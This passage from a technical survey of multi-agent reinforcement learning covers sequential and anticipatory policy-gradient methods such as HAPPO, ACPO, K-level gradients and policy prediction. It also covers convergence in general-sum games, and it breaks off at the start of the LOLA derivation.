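In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhong, Kuba and colleagues describe a one-step game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 0 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and -1 if both choose 1. Starting from (0, 0), either agent can raise the team's reward to 2 by switching alone, but if both switch, it falls to -1.

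Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose 1. The expected reward is

$$J=2x+2y-5xy,$$

so agent 1's slope is $2-5y$ and agent 2's is $2-5x$. If the agents adjust these probabilities directly, starting from zero, both slopes are 2. A step of size $\eta$ takes both probabilities to $2\eta$ and the reward to $8\eta-20\eta^2$. This rises to 0.8 at a step size of 0.2, is back to 0 at 0.4, and reaches -1 at 0.5. The loss comes from the term $-5xy$, the interaction between the two changes, which affects neither slope at the starting point.

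Agents that fully optimise against each other's old policies can do even worse than agents that take a gradient step. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which both agents play 0 with probability above 0.6, so each one's best reply is to play 1. Both switch to 1, and the team gets its lowest possible reward.

Limiting the size of each agent's update doesn't reliably prevent this. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a game in which two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve of variance 1, and the two means start at -0.25 and 0.25. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a limit of 0.5 lets each mean move by at most 1. Agent 1 gains by raising its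 mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean because agent 1's is negative. If both move as far as the limit allows, the means end at 0.75 and -0.75, and the expected reward falls from -0.06 to -0.56. Kuba and colleagues say that the reward decreases along the joint update direction, but it rises at first, as both means approach zero, and the loss comes from moving too far past zero.

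### Updating one agent at a time

A possible remedy comes from the advantage decomposition lemma, the split of the team advantage used earlier to divide noise among co-players. For any ordering of the agents, the advantage of a joint action is the sum of one term $A^i$ per agent, each measured given the actions of the agents before it. The lemma holds in every shared-reward game, without assuming that the team's value splits into separate parts. In the game above, suppose both agents currently play 0 and switch to the joint action (1, 1). Agent 1's switch is worth $2-0=2$. Agent 2's switch, given that agent 1 has already switched, is worth $-1-2=-3$. The sum is $-1$, the true change in reward. If each switch were measured against the old policies instead, each would be worth 2, for a predicted total gain of 4.

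So the agents should update in turn, each accounting for the changes that earlier agents have just made. Agent 1 switches and gains 2. Agent 2 then stays, because staying gives 2 and switching gives -1. In the product game, agent 1 moves its mean to 0.75, and agent 2 then gains by raising its mean to 1.25 rather than lowering it. The expected reward rises to 0.94.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee by extending trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a single-agent method from 2015. TRPO relies on a lower bound on the return of a new policy $\bar\pi$:

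$$J(\bar\pi)\ge J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\bar\pi}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]-C\,D(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The middle term scores the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The last term is a penalty for the error from using the old policy's states, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. If the middle term exceeds the penalty, the new policy is an improvement.

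For a team, the lemma splits the middle term into one part per agent. The penalty splits too, because the agents act independently and the divergences of independent distributions add up. This gives

$$J(\bar\pi)\ge J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^N\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[A^m(s,\bar a^{1:m-1},\bar a^m)\big]-C\,D(\pi^m,\bar\pi^m)\Big],$$

where $\bar a$ marks actions drawn from the new policies. The bracket for agent $m$ depends only on its own new policy and those of earlier agents, so agent $m$ can maximise it once they have updated. If it keeps its old policy, the bracket is exactly zero, so the maximum is never negative. The team's return therefore never falls.

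Kuba and colleagues also prove that the limit points of this procedure are Nash equilibria if the agents update in a random order. If one agent could still gain by changing its policy alone, then whenever it comes first in the order, it can move a small distance towards the better policy. The gain is proportional to the distance, while the penalty shrinks roughly with its square, so for a small enough move the gain exceeds the penalty and learning has not stopped. The proof assumes exact advantages, agents that see the full state, and policies that give every action at least a minimum probability.

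The theoretical penalty is too large for practical use because it permits only tiny steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600. Heterogeneous-Agent TRPO (HATRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on each agent's average KL divergence, and Heterogeneous-Agent PPO (HAPPO) uses PPO's clipping. The improvement guarantee doesn't carry over to these approximations.

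Each agent needs to evaluate its actions against its predecessors' new policies, but the team collected its data with the old ones. Reweighting solves this problem. Agent $m$ multiplies its score by

$$M^m=\hat A(s,a)\prod_{j<m}\frac{\bar\pi^j(a^j\mid s)}{\pi^j(a^j\mid s)},$$

where $\hat A$ is one estimate of the joint advantage that all agents share. In the two-action game, suppose both agents play 1 with probability 0.2. Each has a slope of $2-5\times0.2=1$, so both would like to play 1 more often. Agent 1 goes first and raises its probability to 0.6, a deliberately large step. Its ratio is now 3 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 0. With these weights, the old data give agent 2 a value of $0.8\times0.5\times2-0.2\times3\times1=0.2$ for playing 1 and $0.2\times3\times2=1.2$ for playing 0. The difference of -1 is agent 2's correct new slope, $2-5\times0.6$, so agent 2 learns to play 1 less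 often.

The product of ratios adds noise, mostly for agents late in the order. If each ratio has a variance of 0.04, as in the earlier discussion of PPO, the tenth agent's weight contains a product of nine ratios, and that product has a variance of 0.42.

In the 2021 experiments, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won every battle on three StarCraft maps, so those maps did not show which method was better. On simulated robots whose limbs or joints were separate agents, HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and the margin grew with the number of agents. But IPPO and MAPPO shared one policy among all agents, while the new methods gave each agent its own, so the comparison with them changed both the update method and the policy sharing. Sharing a policy can itself lower the reward. In a game Kuba and colleagues describe, half of the $n$ agents must play 0 and the other half 1, and the best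 shared policy achieves only $2/2^n$ of the optimal reward.

Zhong and colleagues later showed that the guarantee covers a family of methods that measure and limit policy change in several ways. The family includes sequential versions of MADDPG-style algorithms. Across six benchmarks, these methods did better relative to their simultaneous counterparts when the agents' roles differed more. On StarCraft, where agents are mostly alike, they matched or beat the alternatives without sharing parameters.

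Agents may not need to update in random order to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker result. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) bounds how much any agent could have gained over training by using a different policy. The bound yields this equilibrium whether the order is fixed or changes every round, and it grows with the number of agents and the size of the steps.

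### Stuck at a poor equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that one agent can make alone. In the two-action game this is enough, since both equilibria in which the agents don't randomise pay the maximum of 2. Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, use a game where it isn't. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
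|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | -20 | -20 |
| Agent 1 plays B | -20 | 10 | -20 |
| Agent 1 plays C | -20 | -20 | 20 |

All three matching pairs are equilibria. Matsunaga and colleagues start both agents with a probability of 0.6 on A. If the rest is split evenly between B and C, the expected rewards for A, B and C are -5, -14 and -12, so A is each agent's best choice. Independent and sequential updates both end at (A, A), which pays 5. Neither agent then switches to C, because switching alone lowers the reward by 25. If its co-player chooses only between A and C, an agent prefers C only when the co-player plays C more than about 38% of the time. A sequential method with a bonus for random behaviour also ends at (A, A) when the bonus weight is 1. With a weight of 5 it reaches (C, C), but only because that weight happens to suit this game and starting point.

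### Agent-Chained Policy Optimization

Agent-Chained Policy Optimization (ACPO) treats the agents' simultaneous choice of actions as a sequence. Within each time step, each agent in order commits to a probability distribution over its actions, $\varphi^i$, rather than a single action, and the environment moves only after the last agent has committed. Later agents can condition on the earlier distributions but don't see the actions drawn from them. Their belief about those actions, $b^i$, is the product of the earlier distributions.

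If a policy is a fixed rule that maps the state to an action distribution, any agent that knows the state and a co-player's policy can compute that co-player's distribution without communicating. ACPO differs in this respect from the sequential policies of Chen and Zhang, in which agents must see one another's actual choices.

The chain is an ordinary single-agent decision process with $N$ small steps per real step. Each small step has a discount of $\gamma'=\gamma^{1/N}$, so a full round of $N$ steps is discounted by $\gamma$. Applying the single-agent theorem to the chain and grouping the terms by agent gives the decomposition theorem:

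$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{(\gamma')^{N-1}}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\Big[Q^i(s,b^i,\varphi^i)\,\nabla\log\pi^i(\varphi^i\mid s,b^i)\Big].$$

The constant in front appears because the reward arrives only at the last small step, which shrinks every return in the chain by the factor $(\gamma')^{N-1}$. Agent $i$'s critic $Q^i$ learns from the next agent's critic, and the last agent's critic learns from the reward and from agent 1's critic at the next time step. All agents can update at the same time, and their updates together make one step along the gradient of the joint return.

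Matsunaga and colleagues also prove that a tabular version, which stores a separate value and choice for every belief, converges to the best joint policy. They trace it through the three-action game from the worst start, where both agents always play A. In the first round, agent 2 learns that its best reply to each choice by agent 1 is to play the same action. Agent 1 still evaluates its options against the old agent 2, which always played A, so it stays with A. In the second round, agent 1 compares payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 for A, B and C, and moves to C. Agent 2 replies with C, and the team earns 20.

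The escape depends on agent 2 learning replies to choices that agent 1 never makes. A tabular method can update every entry, but an agent that learns from experience gets no practice at these replies. Chen and Zhang's sequential policies had the same problem.

*SeeUPO* (2026) uses a related structure to train multi-turn agents. It treats each turn as a separate agent and updates the turns in reverse order. Because each turn can respond to the ones before it, this fixed order leads to the global optimum, whereas the general theory for teams requires a random order and guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

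### What the practical version leaves out

The exact theorem uses the score of choosing a distribution, whereas PPO needs the score of choosing an action. The PPO version of ACPO therefore optimises a substitute objective that holds the beliefs fixed. Matsunaga and colleagues derive the part of the gradient that this omits, which is the effect of an earlier agent's distribution on later agents' inputs and therefore on their replies. In the three-action game, agent 1 moved to C because it took agent 2's reply into account. Because the substitute omits this effect, the optimality proof for the tabular version doesn't apply to the deep-learning version, which is supported by experiments.

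Those experiments used the same settings for ACPO as for MAPPO. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and deliver shelves, ACPO delivered more than MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on every task, and its lead was largest with 8 and 12 robots. On simulated robots with separately controlled limbs, it matched or beat the alternatives. The mean returns over five runs on SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark, were:

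| Map | QMIX | HAPPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.53 | 15.93 | 16.98 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 14.33 | 11.81 | 12.82 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 14.53 | 13.39 | 15.23 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 13.50 | 10.57 | 13.98 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 14.61 | 10.77 | 13.52 |

ACPO beat HAPPO on all five maps. It also led QMIX on three, but each time by less than the combined sampling error. When Matsunaga and colleagues gave MAPPO the beliefs as extra inputs without the chained advantages, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO, so the extra information alone does not explain the gains.

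When every agent sees the full state, each needs either a copy of every earlier agent's policy or one shared network that it can query for each of them. The last agent makes $N-1$ queries in a row, and the team's total number of queries grows with the square of its size. When agents see only part of the state, they can't compute the earlier agents' action distributions exactly, so each trains a network to predict them from its own history, using the true distributions as targets.

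The approach saves time compared with sequential updates, because all agents learn in parallel. Zhong and colleagues had concluded that the extra time for sequential updates need not be a concern, but the training times that Matsunaga and colleagues report for the warehouse, in hours on one graphics processor, tell against this for larger teams:

| Robots | MAPPO | ACPO | HAPPO | HATRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
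| 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 19 | 32 | 30 |
| 8 | 13 | 20 | 66 | 59 |
| 12 | 16 | 23 | 82 | 90 |

### Backpropagation through a co-player's action

In *Backpropagation Through Agents*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to capture how later agents respond to earlier ones. The agents act in a fixed order, and each sees the actual actions of its predecessors. Agent $i$'s gradient is the sum of two terms. The own-learning term is the usual product of the agent's score and the value of the joint action. The peer-learning term uses the chain rule to trace how agent $i$'s parameters change its action, how that action changes the later agents' probabilities, and how those probabilities change the return.

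The second term requires a derivative with respect to an action, so the method writes each action as a smooth function of the policy's parameters and independent random noise (the reparameterisation trick). For discrete actions, it uses a smooth approximation.

The peer-learning term covers only how co-players react within the same time step. Kim and colleagues had earlier used the same name for a different quantity, an effect on what co-players learn from one update to the next.

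The theorem is flawed because its own-learning term is already the whole gradient. That term uses a value averaged over the later agents' replies, which includes their reaction to agent $i$'s action, as in Chen and Zhang's theorem for sequential policies. Adding the peer-learning term counts that reaction twice. Suppose agent 1 draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, agent 2 copies it with some noise, and the reward is agent 2's number. The expected reward is $\mu$, so its true slope with respect to $\mu$ is 1, but the own-learning term gives 1 and the peer-learning term adds another 1. If the reward is instead agent 2's number minus 1.5 times agent 1's, the true slope is -0.5 but the formula gives 0.5, so agent 1 moves $\mu$ in the wrong direction.

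The extra term may still help in practice by strengthening the signal about coordination. Li and colleagues combined it with PPO and tested it on the Climb Game, where many methods miss the best outcome of 11, and on a similar game with large penalties. Their method reached the best equilibrium in both games, while MAPPO, HAPPO and a version of MAPPO with sequential actions did not. But the sequential MAPPO also found the best outcome when the earlier actions were encoded as longer vectors, which suggests that how the inputs were encoded mattered as much as the peer-learning term.

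The method's clearest advantage was on simulated robots divided among six agents, where sequential MAPPO ended one task with negative rewards. On SMACv2, the method matched or slightly beat the best alternative in test battles on all nine maps. In simulated football, it made little difference on two of the three short drills. It scored highest in the full five-a-side game, though every method had negative scores there. Updating the agents one at a time gave similar results to updating them all together, so sequential updates may matter less when agents already see one another's actions.

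### Updating against the co-players' next policies

K-Level Policy Gradients keep the agents' actions simultaneous and change the policies against which each agent computes its gradient. The idea, from Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is that each agent should respond to what its co-players are about to become. Level 1 is the ordinary simultaneous update. At level $k$, each agent goes back to its original parameters and takes one step against the co-players' level $k-1$ policies:

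$$\theta^i_{(k)}=\theta^i+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i\big(\theta^i,\theta^{-i}_{(k-1)}\big).$$

Each agent ends only one gradient step from where it started, however many levels the agents use, and the intermediate policies serve only to improve the direction of that step. Reddi and colleagues illustrate the improvement with two agents trying to meet quickly on a flat plane. At level 1, each heads for where the other was going before the update. At higher levels, their paths bend towards each other and approach the straight line between them.

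In the two-action game, suppose the agents have nearly equal probabilities of playing 1. To reach the best reward of 2, one must always play 1 and the other never. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary update multiplies any gap between their probabilities by 1.5, a level 2 update by 1.75, and an update at very high levels by 2. Anticipation therefore speeds up the division of roles. But agents that start exactly equal stay equal at every level unless sampling noise separates them.

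The step size must still be small. Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge if $\eta$ is below $1/(L(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $L$ measures how strongly one agent's gradient depends on the others' parameters. In this game the limit is 0.2. With a step of 0.5 from (0, 0), both agents switch at level 1. At level 2 each responds to a co-player that has switched, so both stay at 0, and at level 3 both switch again. Under further conditions on the shape of the returns, repeated updates converge to a nearby local Nash equilibrium, which can be a poor one, as with sequential updates.

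Reddi and colleagues estimate the higher-level gradients from data the team has already collected. For MAPPO, they multiply each sample's weight by the co-players' probability ratios, which brings back the noise from products of ratios. For FACMAC, a relative of MADDPG, they draw the co-players' actions from the updated policies and feed them into the centralised critic.

At level 2, MAPPO matched or beat every alternative on 9 of 11 maps in a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, with ten runs per map. On two maps, one with 27 learning agents, it was the only method to win every battle. On the original benchmark, level-2 FACMAC matched or beat the other methods on all eight maps, and on the two hardest it was the only method to win more than 5% of battles. Level 2 brought most of the benefit, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

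An agent that learns this way treats its co-players' next policies as fixed. In the earlier example of two agents with parameters $x$ and $y$, agent 1 follows the slope of $J^1(x_0,y_1)$ with $y_1$ held constant, even though $y_1$ depends on $x_0$. It therefore anticipates what its co-player will learn but does not try to influence it. Reddi and colleagues also tested POLA, a descendant of LOLA that does differentiate through the co-player's update, and it did worse than level-2 MAPPO on all but one of the maps. They suggest that POLA's usual form, which works well in two-player games of reciprocity, does not extend well to large teams.

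## Self-interested agents that each follow their own gradient, 2000–2022

Sequential updates can keep a team's return from falling because all the agents are maximizing the same function. When agents' rewards differ, an update that raises one agent's return can lower another's, and learning can cycle.

### Two players with two actions

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out what happens in the smallest case, where two agents with two actions each play the same game repeatedly. Agent $i$ plays its first action with probability $p$ and agent $j$ with probability $q$. Write $r_{12}$ for agent $i$'s reward when it plays its first action and agent $j$ its second, and likewise for the other outcomes. Agent $i$'s slope is then

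$$\frac{\partial J^i}{\partial p}=u\,q+r_{12}-r_{22},\qquad u=r_{11}-r_{12}-r_{21}+r_{22}.$$

The number $u$ measures how strongly agent $j$'s choice affects which action agent $i$ prefers. Agent $j$'s slope has the same form, with its own constant $u'$ multiplying $p$. Both agents move along their slopes in infinitely small steps and stop at the edges, where a probability reaches 0 or 1.

The outcome depends on the sign of $uu'$. If $uu'$ is zero, at least one agent has a constant slope and moves to an edge, which makes the other agent's slope constant too. If it is positive, as in the XOR game, where $u=u'=-2$, nearly every starting point leads to an edge or corner. If it is negative, the agents want opposite things, and their policies follow ellipses around the point where both slopes are zero. When that point lies inside the range of possible probabilities, the agents circle it forever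 unless they start on it.

If the policies converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, because each agent's expected reward is linear in its own action probabilities, so if no small change improves it, no large change can either. If the policies cycle instead, the average reward over one cycle equals the reward at its centre, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Singh and colleagues combined these two cases to prove that the agents' average rewards always converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies never converge.

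Matching pennies is the standard example of the circling case. Agent $i$ wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ, and agent $j$'s rewards are the reverse. With $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$, the expected rewards are $xy$ and $-xy$. If the agents circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.8, agent $i$'s expected reward swings between -0.32 and 0.32. It averages 0, the same as at the equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't limit how long a losing spell can last.

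The theorem assumes that both agents know all the payoffs and can see each other's probabilities, not just the actions drawn from them. It also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate, such as $1/k^{2/3}$ at step $k$.

### The xy game and its outward spiral

If the agents' choices need not be probabilities, matching pennies becomes a very simple test of any learning rule. Agent $i$ chooses a number $x$ and receives $xy$, while agent $j$ chooses $y$ and receives $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, because if either agent's number is nonzero, the other agent can gain by changing its own.

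Agent $i$'s slope is $y$ and agent $j$'s is $-x$, so a simultaneous step of size $\eta$ moves $(x,y)$ to $(x+\eta y,\;y-\eta x)$. With a step of 0.5, the point $(2,\,1.5)$ moves to $(2.75,\,0.5)$. Its squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 6.25 to 7.8125, which is 1.25 times as much. The same happens everywhere, because the cross terms cancel:

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

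Ten steps of size 0.5 multiply the squared distance by about 9.3. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, since $1+\eta^2$ is always above 1. If the steps shrink as $1/k^{2/3}$, their squares have a finite sum, so the total growth is limited and the agents end up circling. If the agents instead take turns updating, with steps below 2, the distance also stays bounded, but they still circle.

### Learning faster when losing

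Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, kept the direction of each agent's gradient but varied the step size, following a principle they called "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF). An agent takes small steps when it is winning, meaning that its current policy earns more against the co-player than its equilibrium policy would, and large steps when it is losing.

In the $xy$ game the equilibrium choice $x=0$ gives a payoff of zero, so agent $i$ is winning when $xy$ is positive and agent $j$ is winning when $xy$ is negative. A winning agent always moves away from the equilibrium, and a losing one moves back towards it. Because each agent takes smaller steps when it is winning, it moves away slowly and returns quickly, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. If the steps are tiny and the losing step is twice the winning step, each full turn reduces the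 distance from the equilibrium to a quarter of its previous value.

Bowling and Veloso proved that two agents converge in a restricted class of repeated games if both use the rule. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) point out in *AWESOME* that the guarantee covers two players with two actions each and assumes that each can observe the other's action probabilities. The agent must also know an equilibrium policy in advance to judge whether it is winning, although finding one is usually the purpose of learning.

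### Predicting the co-player's next policy

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, changed the policy against which each agent computes its gradient. The agent first predicts where the co-player is heading, by moving the co-player's policy a distance $\lambda$ along the co-player's own gradient. It then takes an ordinary gradient step against the predicted policy. In the $xy$ game, agent $i$ predicts $y-\lambda x$ and agent $j$ predicts $x+\lambda y$, so the update is

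$$x\to x+\eta(y-\lambda x),\qquad y\to y-\eta(x+\lambda y).$$

With $\eta=\lambda=0.5$ and the same starting point $(2,\,1.5)$, agent $i$ expects $y$ to fall to 0.5 and raises $x$ only to 2.25. Agent $j$ expects $x$ to rise to 2.75 and lowers $y$ to 0.125. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.8125, so the first step reduces it from 6.25 to about 5.08. Prediction adds the term $-\eta\lambda x$ to agent $i$'s update and $-\eta\lambda y$ to agent $j$'s, and both terms move the agents towards the equilibrium. When $\lambda=\eta$, this is the level 2 update that Reddi and colleagues applied to deep networks and larger teams in 2025.

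Zhang and Lesser proved that with infinitely small steps and a sufficiently small prediction length $\lambda$, the policies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. They converge even if only one agent predicts and the other follows its ordinary gradient. With finite steps in the $xy$ game, $\lambda$ must exceed the step size $\eta$ if only one agent predicts, because at $\lambda=\eta$ the agents only circle. In games where $uu'$ is positive, predicting too far ahead can reverse the sign of an agent's slope, and the agents may then settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

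The theorem requires each agent to know the co-player's policy and its gradient or payoffs. Zhang and Lesser designed a practical version that observes only the agent's own rewards and damps the agent's own gradient to approximate the effect of prediction. This version converged in matching pennies and in two games that the theorem doesn't cover, one with three players and one with three actions. Three earlier methods, including one based on WoLF, each failed in one of those two games. In a simulated network of 100 agents that passed tasks to one another, tasks took an average of 24.9 units of time to complete, against 30.3 and 34.3 for two of the earlier methods. The gains were smaller in a packet-routing task, with delivery times of 9.9 against 10.2 and 11.6.

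As in the level 2 update, agent $i$ predicts that its co-player will move to $y-\lambda x$ but treats that value as fixed, although it depends on $x$. At $(2,\,1.5)$ with $\lambda=0.5$, agent $i$ therefore follows a slope of $0.5$ and raises $x$. Its return after the co-player's predicted step is $x(y-\lambda x)$, whose slope in $x$ is $y-2\lambda x$, or $-0.5$ at this point, so an agent that accounted for its influence on the co-player would lower $x$. Accounting for that influence means differentiating through the co-player's step, which is the idea behind LOLA.

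### Solving a small game at every step

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) took anticipation further for two players in a zero-sum game. An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the return minus a penalty for moving far. The paper adds an interaction term, the product of the two agents' parameter changes and the mixed second derivative of the return. Choosing the steps then becomes a small game, and each agent takes its step from that game's Nash equilibrium.

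In the $xy$ game, this means that each agent steps against the position the other actually reaches. From $(2,\,1.5)$ with a step of 0.5 they move to $(2.2,\,0.4)$, since $2+0.5\times0.4=2.2$ and $1.5-0.5\times2.2=0.4$. The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule, with step 0.5 | New point | Squared distance multiplied by | Factor for any step $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | (2.75, 0.5) | 1.25 | $1+\eta^2$ |
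| Policy prediction, $\lambda=\eta$ | (2.25, 0.125) | 0.8125 | $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ |
| Competitive policy optimization | (2.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | $1/(1+\eta^2)$ |

Policy prediction with $\lambda=\eta$ stops moving inward at a step size of 1, where its factor reaches 1, while the last rule moves inward at every step size.

Agents can estimate the mixed second derivative from the episodes they play. Applying the log-derivative identity once for each agent shows that this derivative equals the average, over episodes, of the return multiplied by each agent's summed scores. Prajapat and colleagues prove this formula and a version that uses action values instead of returns. The second version has one term for actions the agents take at the same time and two for the interaction between one agent's earlier actions and the other's current action. They also bound the error of a trust-region variant, but do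 not prove that learning converges.

In experiments, plain gradients diverged at every learning rate in a noisy version of the $xy$ game, and also diverged in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. The new method converged to the equilibrium in all three. Both methods converged in a small soccer game, but agents trained with the new one beat those trained with plain gradients in 74% of matches. Agents trained with MADDPG lost about 80% of their matches against the new method's agents. The new method takes about 1.5 times as long per batch. Its update also needs derivatives for both agents, so it suits a designer who trains both sides better than it suits agents that learn independently.

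### Where plain gradients converge and where they do not

Most of these results concern tiny games, and the spiral might be specific to them. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied a standard control engineering problem in which several agents steer one system, as when two motors move one vehicle. The system's state changes linearly with the agents' controls. Each agent sets its control in proportion to the state and tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. With a single agent, policy gradient reliably finds the best controller.

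With several agents, a point where every agent's gradient is zero is still a Nash equilibrium, provided the starting states vary in every direction, because each agent faces a single-agent problem when the others stay fixed, and in that problem a zero gradient implies an optimal policy. But agents that start near such an equilibrium can move away from it. For example, in a one-step game where two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and receive rewards $2xy-x^2/2$ and $2xy-y^2/2$, each agent's best reply is twice the other's number. At $(0,0)$ neither gains by moving alone, but from $(0.1,\,0.1)$ both slopes are 0.1, and both numbers grow without limit. Only starting points with $x=-y$ lead back to the equilibrium, and a random starting point almost never satisfies this condition.

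Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the same happens in the control problem whenever the equilibrium is a saddle point of the learning process, attracting along some directions and repelling along others. Agents that start at a random point will almost surely fail to reach it, even if they start very close and however small their steps. They assumed that every deviation and every control effort is penalised, and that at least one agent could stabilise the system by itself.

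To see how common such games are, they drew 1,000 random two-agent systems for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% had an equilibrium of this kind. In two such games, agents that started near the equilibrium moved away and settled into cycles. Their average policies did not match the equilibrium either, unlike in matching pennies.

The structure of zero-sum versions of the control problem rules out saddle points of this type, and plain gradients converge at least locally. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence from farther away when one agent leads, the other follows, and the leader uses the natural gradient, which rescales the step to suit the geometry of the problem. The $xy$ game is also zero-sum, but it penalizes neither agent for choosing a large number, so nothing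 damps the spiral.

Plain gradient ascent also converges if all agents are in effect climbing the same function. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov potential game as one with a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that changes by the same amount as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Shared-reward games are a special case. Agent $i$'s return equals $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies, so that term vanishes from agent $i$'s gradient. Agents that each follow their own gradient therefore jointly climb $\Phi$, even without knowing what it is.

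Any point where this climb stops is a Nash equilibrium, by the same argument as in the control problem. Leonardos and colleagues prove that within a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, the agents reach a joint policy from which none could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone, though they may later move away from it. With gradients estimated from samples, the number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, and the agents must keep exploring. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a small enough step size, and agents that see the full state and have a separate probability for each action in each state. The constants are large. For two agents with two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound exceeds a billion steps even if its other constants are 1, though actual learning may be much faster.

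The condition is hard to check one state at a time. In one of their examples, agent A receives 2 in the first state and agent B receives 2 in the second, whatever they do. The state changes exactly when their actions differ. Neither state involves conflict by itself, but the agents are playing matching pennies over which state comes next, so this is not a Markov potential game. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain zero-sum states.

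Convergence also does not guarantee a good outcome, since there may be several equilibria and the potential $\Phi$ need not measure any agent's welfare. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and their expected rewards are $2q-p$ and $2p-q$, the potential is $\Phi=-p-q$, which is highest when both defect.

### Why independent learners end in mutual defection

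In that single round each agent's slope is always -1, so two agents that start at a cooperation probability of 0.5 and take steps of 0.1 both defect with certainty after five steps. Predicting the co-player's next policy does not help, because that policy has no effect on the agent's slope when $u=0$.

Repetition should make cooperation possible, because tit-for-tat rewards it. Policies that look only at the other player's last move show why gradient learners rarely reach cooperation. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability $a$ after the agent cooperates and $b$ after it defects. With these payoffs, the agent's reward in each round is 2 if the co-player cooperates, minus 1 if the agent cooperates. Cooperating now lowers the agent's reward by 1 in this round and adds $2\gamma(a-b)$ on average in the next. The effects on later rounds change the size of the agent's gradient but not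 its sign, so in every situation the gradient favours cooperation if $2\gamma(a-b)>1$ and defection if $2\gamma(a-b)<1$.

For an agent's gradient to favor cooperation at $\gamma=0.96$, the co-player must be at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An untrained policy typically cooperates about half the time regardless of what has happened, so the difference is close to zero. If all of both agents' probabilities of cooperating start at or below 0.5, the difference cannot exceed 0.5. Every small step then lowers every probability, the difference stays too small, and both agents end up defecting in almost every round, for any $\gamma$ below 1. Policy prediction gives the same result because the predicted co-player cooperates even less than the current one.

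Other starting points offer a small chance of cooperation. If $a$ and $b$ were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only about 11% of co-players would reciprocate enough. Even with such a co-player, the agent's gradient raises its probability of cooperating after a defection as well as after cooperation, which can weaken its own reciprocity until the co-player does better by defecting. To keep the co-player learning to cooperate, the agent would have to keep the first probability low and the second high, but its gradient always pushes both in the same direction.

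## LOLA: a gradient through the other agent's next update, 2017–2026

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows only its own gradient does not learn to reciprocate. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2017, an agent evaluates its return after the co-player's next learning step and differentiates through that step. Its gradient therefore includes the effect of its policy on what the co-player learns.

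### Deriving the update

Suppose agent 2 is a naive learner with step size $\eta$. Its next step is $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_2J^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, where $\nabla_2$ means the gradient with respect to agent 2's parameters. A LOLA agent maximises $J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$ instead of $J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. For a small step, this is approximately

$$J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^\top\,\nabla_2J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

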